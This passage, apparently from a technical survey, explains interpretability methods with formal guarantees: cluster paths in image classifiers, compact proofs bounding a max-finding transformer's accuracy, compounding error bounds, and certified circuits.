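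*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found similar clusters on four sets of questions. Its researchers read the steps in each cluster and gave it a name, such as "Detailed Option Evaluation". They interpret the recurrence across subjects as a sign of general patterns of reasoning. Clusters that reflected only a step's position or length would also recur across subjects, though, so an untrained network would be a useful comparison.

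### Cluster paths in vision models

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run *k*-means separately in several layers of an image classifier and describe an image by the list of clusters it passes through, such as 2→1→2→4.

They first tested the method on a network with a known flaw. In its training images, 90% of cats had a red patch and 90% of dogs had a blue one. The network scored 96.5% on similar images but only 54% when the patch colours were random. Two paths contained more than 9,000 of the 10,000 images examined and separated them almost perfectly by patch colour. On one path, 4,576 of the 4,578 images had a blue patch. Clustering therefore found the feature the network relied on, but this feature was simple and dominated the activations.

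To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a separate classifier to predict the network's answer from the path alone. For a network that recognises five hair colours, prediction agreement was only 71% when the path included only five clusters in the final layer, even though that layer computes a score for each colour and the network's answer is the highest score. Adding the clusters from earlier layers raised agreement to 81%, and using 15 clusters in the final layer raised it to about 90%.

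This is a looser test than running the network on cluster centres, because the separate classifier can use any correlation between paths and answers, including ones that the network doesn't use. Paths can also change while the answer stays the same. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler slightly rotated, shifted and resized the images, only 78% of the cluster assignments stayed the same in one test, while accuracy was 92%. They suggest using such changes as an early warning, but some changes may only mean that an activation crossed a cluster boundary that doesn't matter to the network's output.

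Rare paths can also be used to detect unfamiliar images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler summarise each layer's activations by six statistics, such as the largest entry and the average, and replace *k*-means with a method that estimates how probable each summary is. A layer gets a special mark if its summary is too improbable, and the detector flags an image if few or no training images took the same path. They tested networks trained on faces, house numbers and everyday objects against seven kinds of unfamiliar image. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones. The best of three older methods accepted between 21% and 65%, depending on the network.

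The test somewhat favoured the detector, since two of the seven kinds were pure noise and a third came from the collection of images used to choose the number of clusters. The detector can also miss a change that affects the output. In the earlier two-feature network, the unfamiliar activation (10, −1) is nearest to the familiar (10, 1), so a path based on the nearest cluster centre would look normal. The six statistics would differ between those two activations, but they don't depend on the order of the entries, so they can't distinguish (10, 1) from (1, 10).

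## A transformer that finds the largest number, with a proved error bound

Researchers usually compare a simplified model with the original on a sample of inputs, which leaves the other inputs untested. For modular addition they could run every pair, but the number of possible inputs soon becomes too large. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for a whole set of inputs without running the network on each one. The proofs rely on an explanation of how the network works, and the minimum they establish depends partly on how closely the network follows that explanation.

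### Attending to the largest number

The network reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues chose this length because they could still run the network on every sequence and compare their proofs with its true accuracy. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the sequences. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and hidden states of 32 entries. Their average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

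At the last position, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The order of the numbers has little effect. The attention score rises by about 1.236 each time the number increases by 1, so a number gets about e^1.236, or 3.44, times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 5, 40, 12, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest.

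Apart from a small effect of position, the attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix W, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 on average and the second is 13, so a rank-1 approximation captures nearly all of W. In that approximation, the score rises with the number attended to and barely depends on the last number.

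### From a discarded singular value to a safe answer

An attention score has the form xᵀWy, where *x* represents the position that attends and *y* the position it may attend to. Replacing W with its rank-*k* approximation W_k changes the score by xᵀ(W − W_k)y. The discarded part can stretch *y* by at most its largest singular value, s_{k+1}, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Therefore

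|xᵀWy − xᵀW_k y| ≤ s_{k+1} × ‖x‖ × ‖y‖

Suppose s_{k+1} is 0.5, *x* has length 2 and every *y* has length 3. Each score then moves by at most 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The top score could fall by 3 while the runner-up rises by 3, so the top choice stays the same if its lead exceeds 6. With a lead of 5, it may well stay the same, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

Comparing the two scores directly gives a tighter bound. They share the same *x*, so only the difference between the two *y* vectors matters. If those vectors are perpendicular, the distance between them is 3√2, or about 4.24, so a lead above 0.5 × 2 × 4.24 = 4.24 is enough.

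Gross and colleagues use this second version. In their matrix, *x* picks out a row and each *y* picks out a column, so the vectors all have length 1 and different *y* vectors are perpendicular. With a rank-1 approximation, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 × 13, or about 18. The network divides its scores by √32 before softmax, which reduces the maximum change to about 3.3. The larger number's lead grows by about 1.236 for each unit of difference between the two numbers, so when they are at least three apart, the approximation is typically enough to prove that the head attends more to the larger one. A proof of the final answer must also show that this difference in attention is large enough for the copying step to produce the right number.

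### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation never gives a result above the true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on the weights of a particular network. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

They wrote 102 such strategies. One runs the network on every sequence. Another uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so mixing several smaller numbers can't do more harm than repeating the most harmful of them. This strategy therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The other 100 avoid checking these combinations by assuming the worst about different parts of the network separately.

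| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without adjusting for shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with the SVD alone | 4 million | 28.4% |
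| Pairs, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The adjustment for shared variation doubles the proved accuracy in the third row. Suppose a proof involves finding the minimum of *y* + (−*y*), with *y* between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses *y* = 0 in the first part and *y* = 10 in the second. Moving the shared variation into one part before minimising gives the correct answer, 0.

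The low-rank proofs in the table take at least as many operations as the ordinary proof by pairs. Their savings would matter more in larger networks, but would still be limited because Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound the copying step.

Among proofs of the same kind, the bound is usually tighter for networks whose attention matrix is closer to rank 1. With the simple singular-value bound, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in how much of the true accuracy is proved. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for scoring an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But a high bound alone doesn't show understanding, since running the network on every sequence gives the best bound and requires no explanation. Across all 102 strategies, those that use more of the explanation tend to give weaker bounds, because they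 also compress the network more.

Short proofs become much more valuable as the sequences get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, with K equal to 5, 10 or 20. For K = 20, running a network on every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof by combinations of three numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

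### What the proof covers

For K = 4, the guarantee covers all 16.8 million possible sequences. It doesn't cover a sequence of five numbers, or one containing the number 64, for which the network has no vector. The guarantee is about the original network's accuracy, so it could hold even if the network and the simplified model disagree on some sequences. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the computer's rounding errors to later work.

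The percentages assume that all sequences are equally likely. Random sampling would estimate that average more accurately and with less computation. But a proof identifies groups of sequences on which the network must be right, however often they occur. It can therefore give a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences, whereas a bound from sampling can become useless when the distribution changes.

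The new bound may still be low if sequences that the proof could not settle become more common after the shift. For example, the proofs by pairs count a sequence as wrong if its two largest numbers are too close together. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, about 6.9% of the sequences were counted as wrong because of this rule alone.

### Small errors that multiply

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle to shorter proofs "compounding structureless errors". The attention matrix W is the product of four matrices. Two contain the vectors for the 64 numbers, and the other two are the query and key weights. A proof can save work by simplifying each matrix and bounding the product of what the simplifications leave out, instead of computing that product.

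After the researchers removed the leading components, the leftovers looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, the product of these leftovers changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. The table shows what they could prove with different methods.

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 |
| Entries, after multiplying some matrices together | 7.94 |
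| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 |
| Entries, without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 |

A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After the division by √32, the true change of 1.85 becomes 0.33, which is small compared with the gap in attention score of 1.236 between neighbouring numbers. The bound of 97 becomes 17, which is about the gap between two numbers 14 apart. This is why the bound on attention scores that takes the least computation proves an accuracy of only 31.6%.

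Each leftover matrix stretches some directions more than others. A worst-case bound must allow for each matrix producing a vector in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. This alignment is very unlikely for unrelated noise, but the researchers know no way to rule it out with little computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about the typical case.

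The leftovers may not be pure noise, however. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random ones from the same distribution, the largest change was about 1.31, well below the actual 1.85. The errors were also larger for larger numbers. They suggest this is because a large maximum is usually further above the next number, so the network can tolerate more noise when the maximum is large.

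The same problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the bound for a network with many layers as

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

where K is now the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two and 1.3 after three. After 12 layers it exceeds 26,000. With K = 1 it would be only 1.2. The actual error may be small in both cases, because the layers need not stretch it as much as they could.

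This work tries to remove the need to write compact proofs by hand for each task, which is another of their limitations. It uses crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct several layers from one set of features. In principle, one procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. For a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the bounds within single MLP layers were informative, but those for the whole model were too loose to establish anything.

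The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each MLP unit and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature strength at a unit. A training penalty raised this share to 80%, while the reconstruction error grew by 20%. The penalty makes a crosscoder easier to use in a proof, but so far not by enough for the proof to cover a whole language model.

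### Proofs for other small networks

Gross and colleagues' transformers have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to the MLP in modular addition networks with fixed attention, which use the Pizza algorithm. It treats the MLP's sum over 512 units as an approximation to the area under a curve, with each unit as one rectangle. The widths and positions of the rectangles bound the error for all inputs at once, so the network doesn't have to be run on every pair of numbers.

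For the four key frequencies in their main network, they proved upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70% of the quantity the MLP should compute. The actual errors were 3% to 5%. In other networks that fitted the interpretation well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a simple bound that didn't use the interpretation. The actual errors in these networks were below 10%, so using the interpretation typically closed more than half of the gap between the simple bound and the actual error.

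Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved the accuracy of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They built an idealised version of each network from their explanation and calculated how far the right answer's score leads the others in it. They also bounded how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this bound, the real network must be right, as in the example with a lead of 6. The idealised network is symmetrical enough that running it once gives its lead for every input.

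The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for about half of them. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation. An older explanation of the same task gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Patching experiments had seemed to support that older explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same experiments on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true.

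They don't take a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may assume the worst case more often than necessary. The older explanation, for instance, included correct observations about individual units, although its bound was 0%.

### Guarantees that cover less

Other methods prove results only for inputs close to a few chosen ones, rather than for every input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits in image classifiers that stay close to the full network's output under any sufficiently small change to a given image. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use existing verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs across the infinitely many images close to the given one.

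Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar software to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models. For a given sentence, they define a region around the hidden states that its paraphrases produce, and bound how far the replacement can differ from the original anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, both the proved bound and the largest error found by a deliberate search grew in later layers. The search result shows that the sparse autoencoders and transcoders were less faithful in those layers, so the looser bound was not just a weakness of the software.

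Special training reduced the proved error bound of one GPT-2 autoencoder by about 90%, but Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest throughout the region. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. The software can't yet handle the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff defined a separate region at each layer instead of following the effects of a changed sentence from the input onwards.

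*Certified Circuits* instead guarantees that a circuit doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. The method deletes each example with probability *p*, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if more than a share τ of the searches select it, excludes it if more than that share reject it, and otherwise makes no decision. The guarantee holds for up to *r* added, removed or replaced examples, where *r* is log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

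The formula holds because a search deletes all r changed examples with probability pʳ, and the changes then cannot affect its result. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, five changes lower the share by at most 0.41, which leaves a majority of at least 0.54. Six could lower it to 0.48, so the guarantee covers at most five changes. Because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of searches, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

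On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee doesn't involve comparing the circuits with the full network. A search method that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every set of examples would be perfectly stable, even if that circuit was unrelated to how the network works.
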